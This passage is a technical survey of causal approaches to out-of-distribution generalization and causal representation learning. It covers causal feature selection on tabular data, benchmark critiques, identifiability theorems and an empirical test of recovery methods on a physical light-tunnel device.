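In photographs, it is hard to tell whether a model has found causal features at all. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this difficulty by using tables with named columns, such as education and smoking. Their 16 tasks include predicting diabetes, unemployment, income, voting and deaths in hospital. Using published research and expert advice, they sorted the columns of each table by hand:

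- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue. For diabetes, they are sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
- *Arguably causal* features include all of these, plus others that may affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. Obesity and diet are examples.
- *Anti-causal* features are effects of the target. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure and heart disease, so these belong here.

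In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new ones. Models that used only causal features were no better at keeping their accuracy in a new environment, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more of it. The one apparent exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model's accuracy was stable because it simply predicted the most common outcome.

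Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had them, even though such features should be risky if their relationship with the target changes a lot. Models that used only anti-causal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new environments.

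Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods on the eight tasks that had enough training environments. None improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of the six tasks where they applied it, which fits how conservative it has been on artificial data.

To check their sorting, they drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. Subsets did significantly better than the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Even this exception doesn't support selecting causal features, because the better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which clearly affects the answer.

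But the causal sets were often tiny. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt classed 5 of 7,491 features as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal. The theoretical guarantee for causal predictors requires all the direct causes, and a model with sex, education, marital status and former smoking lacks many of the causes of diabetes. The comparison therefore tests models that keep only the causes someone is sure of, which is often the only practical option, but it doesn't test a complete causal model. Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory but cast doubt on whether its assumptions hold in this kind of data.

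*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that some of the causal features had relationships with the target that changed between environments, while some non-causal features had stable relationships that models with all the features could use. It criticises Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before choosing the features. But checking stability first means selecting features because they are stable, whether or not they are causes. Causal effects also differ between places in the social sciences. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

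### Is the training at fault?

In *Against All Likelihood*, published in November 2026, Lopez-Paz wrote that the empirical evidence that IRM outperforms ordinary training "was limited". One reason he gives is that a label such as "cow" provides only a few bits of information and doesn't indicate what in the picture justifies it, so many mechanisms fit the labels. The other is that IRM's two-level optimization problem is non-convex and hard to compute, which led researchers to use approximations such as IRMv1.

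The DomainNet results are consistent with a training problem. Even with the oracle, IRM reached only 36.0%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary training, so a poor choice among the trained models can't explain the gap. IRM's scores on this data set also varied much more between repetitions. But the penalty could also have caused the gap by removing useful features, and the averages aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

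On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 can find a good solution that the selection rule then discards. Better optimisation wouldn't fix this, or the cases from the previous section where the exact solution of the IRM problem relies on spurious features.

### Shifts that reward the shortcut

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the shifted test, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. If shortcuts were doing serious harm, the models that exploited them most successfully in training should do worse on the shifted test. The pattern is the opposite of the usual expectation, which *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM in text classification, states as ordinary training failing badly once its shortcuts vanish.

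*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the benchmarks are at fault. A data set can test reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature's relationship with the label changes enough between training and testing to lower the accuracy of models that use it. The paper derives conditions for such a change and shows that, when they hold, the strong positive relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears.

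In Colored MNIST, the shape rule beats the colour rule only if colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time in the test environment. At 80% agreement, the colour rule would lose five points and still win. The colour rule would therefore rank first on a benchmark with a milder shift, even though colour's correlation with the label had weakened. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition, that non-causal correlations must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test environment.

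Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in the DomainBed datasets other than Colored MNIST, the environments change what the pictures look like but probably not which label belongs to a given picture. This resembles covariate shift, where IRM has no theoretical advantage over ordinary training.

WILDS, a benchmark released in 2021, uses shifts that occur in practice, such as moving from one hospital's tissue slides to another's. In the paper that introduced it, accuracy dropped substantially in the new conditions, and existing methods for handling shifts didn't close the gap. By 2025 researchers were questioning whether its data sets could show the benefit of removing spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined image data sets from DomainBed and WILDS and found "accuracy on the line" in many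 of them, meaning that models with higher accuracy in the original conditions also tended to have higher accuracy in the new ones. A method's average score on WILDS is therefore weak evidence about spurious features.

The same account describes a real danger in a set of chest X-rays, where images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube would score well on similar images but miss untreated patients, who are the ones a diagnosis would help.

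Averages can hide failures of this kind. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which accuracy on the line breaks down. They found groups, sometimes containing more than half of a test set, on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate. Such a search can turn up misleading groups by chance, but the result is more credible because the groups were semantically coherent, meaning that their examples shared recognisable content.

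This explanation accounts for why IRM succeeded with the oracle on Colored MNIST but not elsewhere in DomainBed. It doesn't show that invariance methods would win on better benchmarks, since IRM may also do badly on tests where relying on shortcuts lowers accuracy. It also doesn't show how often such severe shifts occur in practice. If most shifts are mild, as in the tabular datasets that Nastl and Hardt studied, ordinary training is the sensible default. Least squares likewise beat the causal rule under small shifts in the anchor regression example.

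A later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that sharply change a spurious relationship. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to those who propose causal methods to produce real data sets where the methods succeed. They point to a few candidates, including pneumonia deaths outside hospital and changes in a hospital's record system. They also cite promising results for causal methods on Terra Incognita and on a version of PACS with a spurious feature.

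### Features the network already has

Ordinary training may learn the right features but give them the wrong weights. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports that networks that rely on the background often still contain features of the object. Retraining only the last layer matched or beat the leading specialised methods on tests of spurious features, with much less computation. It also significantly reduced reliance on backgrounds and textures in large networks trained on ImageNet.

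A common test is Waterbirds, which asks whether a picture shows a landbird or a waterbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Suppose that the lower layers of a network supply two features. One identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time, the other identifies the background perfectly, and the errors of the first have nothing to do with the background. The best last layer weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

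$$w_{\text{bird}} = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.2, \qquad w_{\text{background}} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9.$$

Whenever the bird and the background suggest different labels, the network predicts the one that matches the background. It therefore correctly classifies 95% of pictures like those in training but misclassifies every bird on the wrong background.

If we now retrain the last layer on pictures in which half the birds of each kind appear on each background, the background predicts the kind of bird correctly half the time, so its weight becomes $\ln 1 = 0$. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background rises from 0% to 90%, although the lower layers haven't changed.

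If this happens in real networks, methods such as IRM are aimed largely at the wrong part of the network, because the representation is already good enough. But retraining needs data in which the spurious relationship is broken, and collecting such data requires knowing which relationship is spurious. IRM is meant to work without that knowledge. The success of retraining shows that the features are available, but not that the original environments contain enough information to choose between them.

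Retraining also can't restore a feature that the lower layers have discarded. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied an objective that gives each class a compact representation and keeps the classes apart. A network trained from scratch with this objective correctly classified 57% of landbirds over water and only 11% of waterbirds over land.

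They also prove that a representation which keeps only the background can get arbitrarily close to the objective's best value. If the background contradicts the label in 1% of training pictures and 99% of test pictures, the resulting classifier misclassifies 99% of the test pictures. Requiring the same coding rule to be optimal in every training environment doesn't exclude this representation. That requirement applies to how the data are coded, not to the predictions, so the theorem isn't about IRM. If the background's reliability differed between training environments, IRM's condition would reject the representation.

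### Discarding useful features

An invariance method can also do badly because it succeeds in removing everything that varies. This is costly when some causes are missing from the data, as they usually are. Suppose that

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + U + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow U + \text{noise of variance } v,$$

where $U$ is a hidden cause of $Y$, and $X_1$, $U$ and the noise in $Y$ are independent with variance 1. $X_2$ doesn't cause $Y$, but it carries information about $U$. If $v = 1$, the best rule is $X_1 + 0.5X_2$, with an error of 1.5. Using $X_1$ alone gives an error of 2.

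If a second training environment has $v = 3$, the best weight on $X_2$ there is 0.25. This differs from the best weight in the first environment, so a strict invariance method drops $X_2$ and has an error of 2 in every environment. The rule fitted to the first environment keeps $X_2$ and has an error of $1.25 + 0.25v$, which is lower than 2 whenever the noise $v$ is below 3.

Dropping $X_2$ doesn't even guarantee stability. If the variance of $U$ rises from 1 to 4 while $v$ stays at 1, the error rises from 2 to 5 for the rule that uses only $X_1$, but only from 1.5 to 2.25 for the rule that also uses $X_2$, because $X_2$ partly reflects the change in $U$.

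*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) argues that when only some of a target's causes are observed, requiring invariance can discard important signals, and a shift in the unobserved causes can break the relationship between the target and the observed ones. If the discarded signals keep a stable relationship with the target under the shift that occurs, the paper argues, invariant methods often do worse than ordinary training. This fits Nastl and Hardt's finding that adding effects of the target to an incomplete set of causes improved accuracy in new environments.

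Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason for using every feature. If two environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the features are detailed enough to tell these kinds apart, the best prediction for each kind is the same in both. A model close to the best predictor in one environment will then do well in the other, leaving an invariance penalty nothing to correct. Modern methods for tabular data often get close to the best predictor with relatively few features.

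### Pretrained models

For all but the two MNIST data sets, DomainBed fine-tunes a ResNet-50 pretrained on other pictures. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the definition of the task doesn't mention pretraining, even though the test environment is supposed to be unseen. Apparent generalization from photographs to sketches may therefore partly reflect what the network learned during pretraining.

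The problem grows with the size of the pretraining set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that ImageNet-era tests used picture styles absent from the training data. Web-scale data sets cover so many styles that they may include those in the test. If they do, a high score on cartoons doesn't show that the model could have recognised them after seeing only photographs. Comparisons between training methods are affected too, because a penalty applied during fine-tuning can improve results less if the pretrained features already cover the test environment.

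However, pretraining doesn't remove the conflict between familiar and shifted data. Rubachev and colleagues also tested pretrained models for tables, which take the training examples as context and make predictions without further training. Recent versions generally improved with more examples, even on shifted tests. But under stronger shifts, more ordinary training data could still reduce accuracy. Including examples from closer to the test conditions raised accuracy but did not prevent this decline.

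## Can the hidden causes behind data be recovered uniquely?

Invariance methods look for one good predictor of one label, and the features it uses may blend several causes together. *Causal representation learning* has a larger aim, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations such as pixels. If $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the latent variables, the learner sees only

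$$x = f(z_1, \dots, z_n),$$

where the mixing function $f$ is unknown. It has to work out both the latent variables and how they affect one another.

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with a hand and a cube. When one finger moves, the cube falls and many pixels change, but the only causal variables that change are the positions of the finger and the cube. A model with those variables could predict the effect of moving the finger, unlike a classifier that recognises cubes.

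Recovering the latent variables could also help with prediction. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) first recovers the latent variables, then identifies which are direct causes of the label, and then trains a predictor on those alone. This replaces IRM's two-level optimization problem with separate steps. It gives a guarantee for nonlinear models, which IRM lacks, but needs assumptions about the distribution of the latent variables that IRM doesn't make.

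### Rotating two Gaussian variables

Suppose that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and that each has a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$a = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both $a$ and $b$ also have mean 0 and variance 1. They are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, so they are independent. The pair $(a, b)$ therefore has the same distribution as $(z_1, z_2)$. A mixing function that first converts $a$ and $b$ back into $z_1$ and $z_2$ and then applies $f$ would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no amount of data can show which pair is the real one.

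An intervention could show whether $a$ and $b$ are the separate causes. If someone holds $z_1$ at 3, then $a + b$ equals $3\sqrt2$, or about 4.24, in every picture. If $a$ and $b$ were the separate causes, holding one fixed would leave the other free to vary, so their sum would not stay constant. This argument depends on knowing that the intervention affected only one variable.

Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which models many measurements with a few hidden factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the problem by counting parameters. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariances. Ten measurements have only 55 distinct variances and covariances, which is too few to determine the 100 entries of a mixing matrix for ten factors.

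*Independent component analysis* (ICA) can recover independent latent variables from a linear mixture, up to their order, sign and scale, if the variables are not Gaussian. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be zero. ICA uses this loss of independence to distinguish the original variables from rotated ones.

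### Nonlinear mixing

Non-Gaussian variables aren't enough to make the hidden causes uniquely recoverable when the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the reason to a construction published by Darmois in 1952 and generalised by Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999. For example, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. A person's height and percentile together determine their weight.

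Height and the weight percentile could therefore be two independent sources of the data, and so could weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight. The construction can also start from any smooth combination of height and weight, so there are infinitely many such pairs, and independence alone can't identify the true one. Rescaling can even give each pair the same distributions as the true sources.

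*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this result for *disentanglement*, the attempt to give each underlying factor its own variable. For any two or more independent latent variables with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one functions leave the distribution unchanged and make every new variable depend on every old one.

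For example, we can take two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, convert each to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the pair as before, and convert back. The point $(0.90, 0.50)$ becomes about $(1.28, 0)$, then $(0.91, 0.91)$, and finally $(0.82, 0.82)$. The new variables are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the originals. A method that separates the original variables perfectly therefore mixes the new ones, and we can't tell from the data which pair it should have separated.

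The theorem covers arbitrary mixing functions, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable model could exploit. They therefore also tested whether existing methods exploit such structure. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of each method's penalty, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images with known factors. All six methods were versions of the *variational autoencoder*, which uses one network to compress each input to a few latent numbers and another to reconstruct the input from them.

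The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. Settings chosen for one score on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 81% of the time on the same data set with a new seed, but only 59% of the time on a different data set, which is not much better than chance. As with the pixelated ImageNet pictures in the first section, models from the same pipeline differed in a way the training objective did not control.

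### An observed variable that changes the latent ones

One remedy is to record something that changes the distribution of the latent variables, such as the time, a class label or the environment. In the Gaussian example, suppose a second environment raises the variance of $z_1$ from 1 to 4. The variances of $a$ and $b$ both become 2.5, and their correlation becomes 0.6. Since $a$ and $b$ are no longer independent, a learner that requires independence in every environment can reject them.

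But if the second environment changes only the average of $z_1$, $a$ and $b$ remain independent Gaussians with new averages. They still fit both environments, and the learner can rule them out only if it knows that just one latent variable changed. Montagna and Locatello's method for observed variables had the same difficulty with shifts in averages.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove a general result of this kind. Let $u$ be the recorded variable. Once $u$ is known, the $n$ latent variables must be independent, with a density of the form

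$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{i,j}(z_i)\,\lambda_{i,j}(u)\Big].$$

Here the functions $Q_i$ and $T_{i,j}$ are fixed, the numbers $\lambda_{i,j}(u)$ change with $u$, and $Z_i(u)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a Gaussian whose variance changes, $k = 1$ and $T$ is the square of the variable. If the mean can change as well, $k = 2$. The theorem also assumes that:

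1. The data are $x = f(z) + \text{noise}$, where $f$ is the same for every $u$ and never gives two different values of $z$ the same output.
2. The noise is independent of $z$ and doesn't destroy information about the distribution of $f(z)$. (Formally, its characteristic function is zero at most on a set of measure zero.)
3. The functions $T_{i,1}, \dots, T_{i,k}$ are differentiable almost everywhere, and none of them is a linear combination of the others on any set of positive measure.
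4. There are $nk + 1$ values of $u$ for which the $nk$ differences $\lambda(u_j) - \lambda(u_0)$ are linearly independent.

Any two models of this form that give the same distribution of $x$ for every $u$ then satisfy

$$T\big(f^{-1}(x)\big) = A\,\tilde T\big(\tilde f^{-1}(x)\big) + c,$$

where the tildes mark the second model, $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ is a constant vector. The data therefore fix the functions $T$ of the latent variables up to a linear blend. Two further theorems remove the blend under mild smoothness conditions, provided that $k$ is at least 2 or that $k = 1$ and each $T$ both rises and falls, as a square does. Each learned variable then depends on just one true variable.

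With ten latent variables, condition 4 requires 11 values of $u$ if only the variances change and 21 if the means change too. How the variances or means differ across these values also matters. For two latent variables, environments with variances $(1,1)$, $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$ satisfy the condition, but $(1,1)$, $(4,4)$ and $(9,9)$ don't, because the two variances always change together and the rotated pair $a$ and $b$ fits all three environments.

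The proof uses subtraction, like Montagna and Locatello's method. Without noise and with $k = 1$, the log-density of $x$ is the sum of the terms $\lambda_i(u)\,T_i(z_i)$, a term that depends only on $u$, and a term that involves the mixing function and is the same for every $u$. Subtracting one environment's log-density from another's removes this last term. With enough environments, the remaining linear equations determine the $T_i(z_i)$ up to a linear blend.

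### Pairs of observations and simpler mixing functions

Pairs of observations can take the place of the recorded variable. Suppose each pair shows a scene before and after only some of its latent variables change, with the mixing function held fixed. In the Gaussian example, if $z_1$ changes and $z_2$ doesn't, $a$ and $b$ both change by the same amount. A learner that looks for variables that change one at a time would therefore choose $z_1$ and $z_2$ over $a$ and $b$. This requires changes to be *sparse*, meaning each affects only a few latent variables. If two variables change together in every pair, the learner can't separate them this way.

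Schölkopf and colleagues expect a change to affect only a few of the right causal variables, even when it alters every pixel. They cite a proof that this sparsity is enough to separate the variables if the training data are suitable. But they add that the variables a learner can extract, and their level of detail, depend on the shifts and interventions it observes.

The other approach restricts the mixing function, so it needs no recorded variable. The restriction can easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a smooth mixing function that preserves all lengths and angles locally must be a rotation or reflection followed by a shift. This restriction rules out all nonlinear mixing, and Gaussian latent variables could still be rotated. They cite weaker restrictions that give identifiability in particular models, such as a mixing function made of linear pieces, or one in which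 each latent variable affects only a few observed variables.

### Grades of identifiability

Even the strongest theorems usually leave something undetermined. For example, a picture doesn't determine which latent variable comes first or whether a position is measured in centimetres or inches. The table shows what the learned variables could be when the true ones are $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$.

| Identified up to | Possible learned variables |
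|---|---|
| Nothing (exact recovery) | $z_1,\ z_2,\ z_3$ |
| Relabelling and rescaling | $2z_2,\ -z_1,\ 0.5z_3$ |
| Relabelling and a one-to-one function of each variable | $z_2^3,\ \tanh z_1,\ z_3$ |
| Blocks | $z_1$, and a pair such as $z_2 + z_3,\ z_2 - z_3$ |
| An invertible linear blend and a shift | $z_1 + z_2,\ z_2 + z_3,\ z_1 + z_3$ |

The grades of identifiability can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. A linear blend mixes the variables but keeps straight lines straight, while applying a one-to-one function to each variable keeps them separate but can distort their scales. In *block* identifiability, the learner recovers a group of variables without separating its members.

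The grade of recovery needed depends on the use. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that recovery up to a nonlinear function isn't enough to estimate the average effect of a treatment if the treatment or the outcome is latent. Suppose the outcome is 0 or 4 equally often without treatment and always 3 with it. The treatment raises the average by 1. If the learner recovers the cube of the outcome, the averages are 32 without treatment and 27 with it, so the treatment appears to lower the outcome. Measuring the outcome directly would solve the problem.

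A lower grade of identifiability can be enough for variables that affect both the treatment and the outcome. Yao and colleagues point out that an analyst can adjust for several such variables without separating them, as long as the blend of them is invertible. Similarly, someone who only wants a stable predictor may need to recover the invariant features as a block, but not individually.

The usual scores for checking recovery can be high even when recovery has failed. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied the *mean correlation coefficient*, which matches each learned variable with a true one and averages the correlations. When the true variables were strongly correlated, learned variables that blended them scored up to 0.97 out of 1. Correlation between the true variables can raise the score even if the blends stay the same. If the true variables have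 equal variance, the blends $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ and $0.5z_1 + z_2$ score 0.89 when the true variables are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Another common score was perfect even when the learned representation had lost nine of ten factors.

### Interventions with unknown targets

Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the latent variables are independent given $u$, so none can cause another within an environment. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow such effects in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. They treat the differences between environments as interventions and assume little about these interventions. An intervention can be *hard*, cutting a variable off from its causes, or *soft*, only changing how the variable responds to them. It can affect one latent variable or several, and the learner doesn't need to know which ones.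 Soft interventions are common in genetics, where some techniques change a gene's activity without removing every other influence on it.

Earlier results relied on more restrictive assumptions. Some required a linear or polynomial mixing function. Others required each environment to change only one latent variable, or the researcher to know which environments changed the same one. Ng and colleagues prove that for interventions on single variables, knowing which environments changed the same variable amounts to knowing every intervention's target, apart from the variables' names.

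Their first theorem makes the following assumptions:

1. The mixing function is smooth, invertible and the same in every environment.
2. The latent variables have the same causal graph in every environment, with no loops.
3. Each latent variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise. The functions and the noise can both change between environments.
4. The latent density is positive everywhere and has third derivatives.
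5. The distribution is *faithful* to the graph, meaning that no causal connection disappears because effects cancel exactly.
6. The environments vary enough. For each environment, list the first, second and third partial derivatives of the logarithm of the latent density, leaving out those that the graph forces to be zero. At every point, the differences between these lists must be linearly independent in as many directions as the list has entries. The same must hold for any subset of the latent variables that includes all its members' causes, direct and indirect.

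Given the exact distribution of $x$ in every environment, a procedure that fits all these distributions while keeping the graph sparse then recovers the whole causal graph, except for the names of the variables. Each learned variable depends on one true variable and may also depend on some of that true variable's direct causes, but on nothing else. These can only be direct causes that also directly cause everything the true variable directly causes.

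In the chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$, the procedure therefore recovers $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately, but the third learned variable may be a blend of $z_3$ and $z_2$. Replacing $z_3$ with $z_3 + z_2$ adds $z_2$ to the function that produces the third variable, and the result still satisfies the assumptions in every environment. Replacing $z_2$ with $z_2 + z_1$ would make $z_3$ depend on $z_1$ as well, and the procedure selects the graph without that extra link. A hard intervention on $z_3$ would resolve the ambiguity if it were known to be hard, because $z_3$ would become independent of $z_2$, while $z_3 + z_2$ would still depend on $z_2$.

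The third derivatives show the direction of causation. If a variable causes none of the others, the logarithm of the density is quadratic in that variable, so the second derivative with respect to it is constant and the third derivatives obtained by differentiating again are zero. These are generally nonzero for a variable that affects others through a nonlinear function. The procedure can therefore find a variable that causes no others, set it aside and repeat, as Montagna and Locatello's method does. If every function were linear in every environment, these third derivatives would all be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply.

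The theorem requires at least

$$3n + 3E + T - 2S + 1$$

environments, where $E$ is the number of links in an undirected version of the graph that also joins any two causes of the same variable, $T$ is the number of triangles in that version, and $S$ is the number of variables that cause no others. A chain of three variables requires 14 environments and a chain of ten requires 56. An earlier theorem by Zhang and coauthors (2024), which allows equally general interventions, needs only 9 and 30, but it recovers the undirected version of the graph and can leave more of the variables blended.

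Unlike invariant causal prediction, the theorem allows every equation among the latent variables to change, and relies instead on the mixing function staying the same. Ng and colleagues have weakened the assumptions about interventions considerably, but the theorem still excludes non-Gaussian noise and hidden influences that affect several latent variables. They tested it only on simulated data with a few latent variables.

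### What the theorems don't cover

Both theorems assume that the exact distribution of the data is known. With a finite sample, the learner has to tell similar distributions apart, and the conditions on variety don't require the differences to be large. If the second environment in the Gaussian example raised the variance of $z_1$ from 1 to 1.02 instead of 4, the correlation between $a$ and $b$ would be about 0.01. Even if $a$ and $b$ could be measured directly, it would take about 40,000 examples for that correlation to exceed twice its standard error.

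The theorems also don't guarantee that training will find the model they describe. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that their version of the variational autoencoder recovers the latent variables, up to the blend described above, but the proof assumes infinite data, a family of approximations that includes the correct one, and training that reaches the maximum of its objective. Ng and colleagues' procedure must also search over graphs, and in their experiments they tested a simplified version without one of its constraints.

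Some of the assumptions concern things nobody has observed, such as the number of latent variables or the shape of their distribution. A model can fit every environment perfectly even if these assumptions are false, and its variables then needn't correspond to anything real. Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit to show how hard it can be even to say what the true variables are. Temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current together determine the voltage. All four quantities can be measured, but only two can vary freely, so temperature and current would be a complete description, and so would all four. Which description is better depends on the task.

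Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their result covered both discrete and continuous observations, but withdrew the claim about discrete ones after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible in the discrete case.

Even a correct theorem whose assumptions hold gives no guarantee about inputs that the training distribution never produces. The equation that relates two models in Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem holds only for values of $x$ that the latent variables can produce in training. If an object's position always lies between 0 and 1 in the training data, two networks can recover it perfectly over that range and give different answers when the object is at 2. The adder had the same problem with the fourth digit, but here the network has to work out the position as well as what follows from it.

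Ng and colleagues avoid this formally by assuming that the latent density is positive everywhere, so no value is impossible. In practice, a million draws from a standard Gaussian contain on average fewer than one value more than 5 standard deviations from the mean. The theorem still applies to the exact distribution beyond that range, but the sample contains almost no data there to constrain a network trained on it.

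A new environment can also change the mixing function itself, for example if someone replaces the camera lens. Lu and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, because otherwise it would be impossible to infer the latent variables in an unseen environment.

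## Do the recovery methods work when the true causes are known?

Checking whether a method has recovered the hidden causes requires data whose causes are already known, so researchers have mostly tested new methods on artificial data, usually generated to fit the method's own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a physical device instead.

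A method may do poorly in such a test because the data violate an assumption of the theorem behind it, because training fails to reach the solution that the theorem describes, or because the score measures something other than recovery.

### The light tunnel

The device is a long chamber containing a coloured lamp, a camera and two polarizers, filters that dim the light by different amounts depending on how they are turned. The researchers control five inputs, which are the true causes: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the polarizers. The observations are the camera's pictures and the readings of several light, current and angle sensors.

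Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the lamp settings until the picture is overexposed, and the polarizers scale the light by a factor proportional to $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ plus a small constant. That factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polarizers' frames form a ring in the picture that reveals each angle separately. When Gamella and colleagues trained a small network with the true inputs as labels, it explained about 98% of the inputs' variance in new pictures, so the pictures contain the information that a recovery method needs.

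The researchers set the inputs, so they could choose whatever causal structure a theorem requires. The experiment therefore tests assumptions about how causes produce observations, but not about how real causes affect one another.

Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families:

- A *contrastive* method compares environments. It received 10,000 pictures without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the average of one input.
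- A *multiview* method compares different measurements of the same scene and keeps the information they share. It received the pictures and the sensor readings.
- CITRIS, a method for sequences, trained on 80,000 consecutive pictures with a record of which input, if any, the researchers had reset at each step.

They also ran every method on a synthetic copy of the data, in which a program computed the sensor readings from the same inputs and a small network generated the images. The table gives five-run averages for two of the methods. MCC is the mean correlation coefficient, and $R^2$ is the share of a cause's variance that the learned variables explain.

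| Method and measure | Perfect score | Real data | Synthetic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average $R^2$ with the matching cause | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest $R^2$ with a different cause | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On the real data, the contrastive method also produced very different causal graphs from one run to the next. CITRIS assigned its learned variables to causes they barely predicted.

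The multiview method succeeded once, when Gamella and colleagues paired the pictures with sensors that respond only to the lamp. It recovered the three colours, even though different lamp settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed on a task that should have been easier, where they paired the pictures with an angle sensor whose reading is almost exactly proportional to the angle. The network for the sensor learned the angle, but the one for the pictures did not. The results on the synthetic copy were about the same.

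### What the synthetic copy rules out

In the real tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add noise, so the same inputs give slightly different pictures, while in the synthetic copy they always give the same picture. CITRIS and the multiview method did no better on the copy, so the quirks of real equipment can't be the main reason they failed. The remaining explanations are problems in training, unsuitable networks, too few examples, or an assumption that both versions of the data violate.

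Gamella and colleagues also trained the multiview method's image network with the true angles as labels, and its $R^2$ was 0.993. The network can therefore extract the angles, but training without labels didn't lead it to do so. This points to a failure of training, although they don't rule out that violated assumptions contributed. They have no specific explanation for CITRIS's failure, and its many interacting parts make a fault hard to locate.

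The contrastive method, however, did fairly well on the copy and badly on the real data, and Gamella and colleagues conclude that it is highly sensitive to noise. Its implementation assumes that the causes determine the picture exactly. The theory can be extended to noise that is simply added to the picture, but the tunnel's noise doesn't have that form, because its strength changes with the polarizers. The copy also smooths out some fine detail in the reflections, so noise isn't the only difference between the two data sets. Either way, the result doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to data that meet its assumptions.

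Gamella and colleagues tried to rule out ordinary mistakes. They tested their set-up on synthetic data like those in the original papers, and the inventors of the contrastive and multiview methods helped them run the code. They tried 54 combinations of settings for the contrastive method, and none had an average score above 0.36. But they found that details of preparation and network design could change results drastically. For example, the contrastive method failed whenever the noise in the artificial causal model had a nonzero average.

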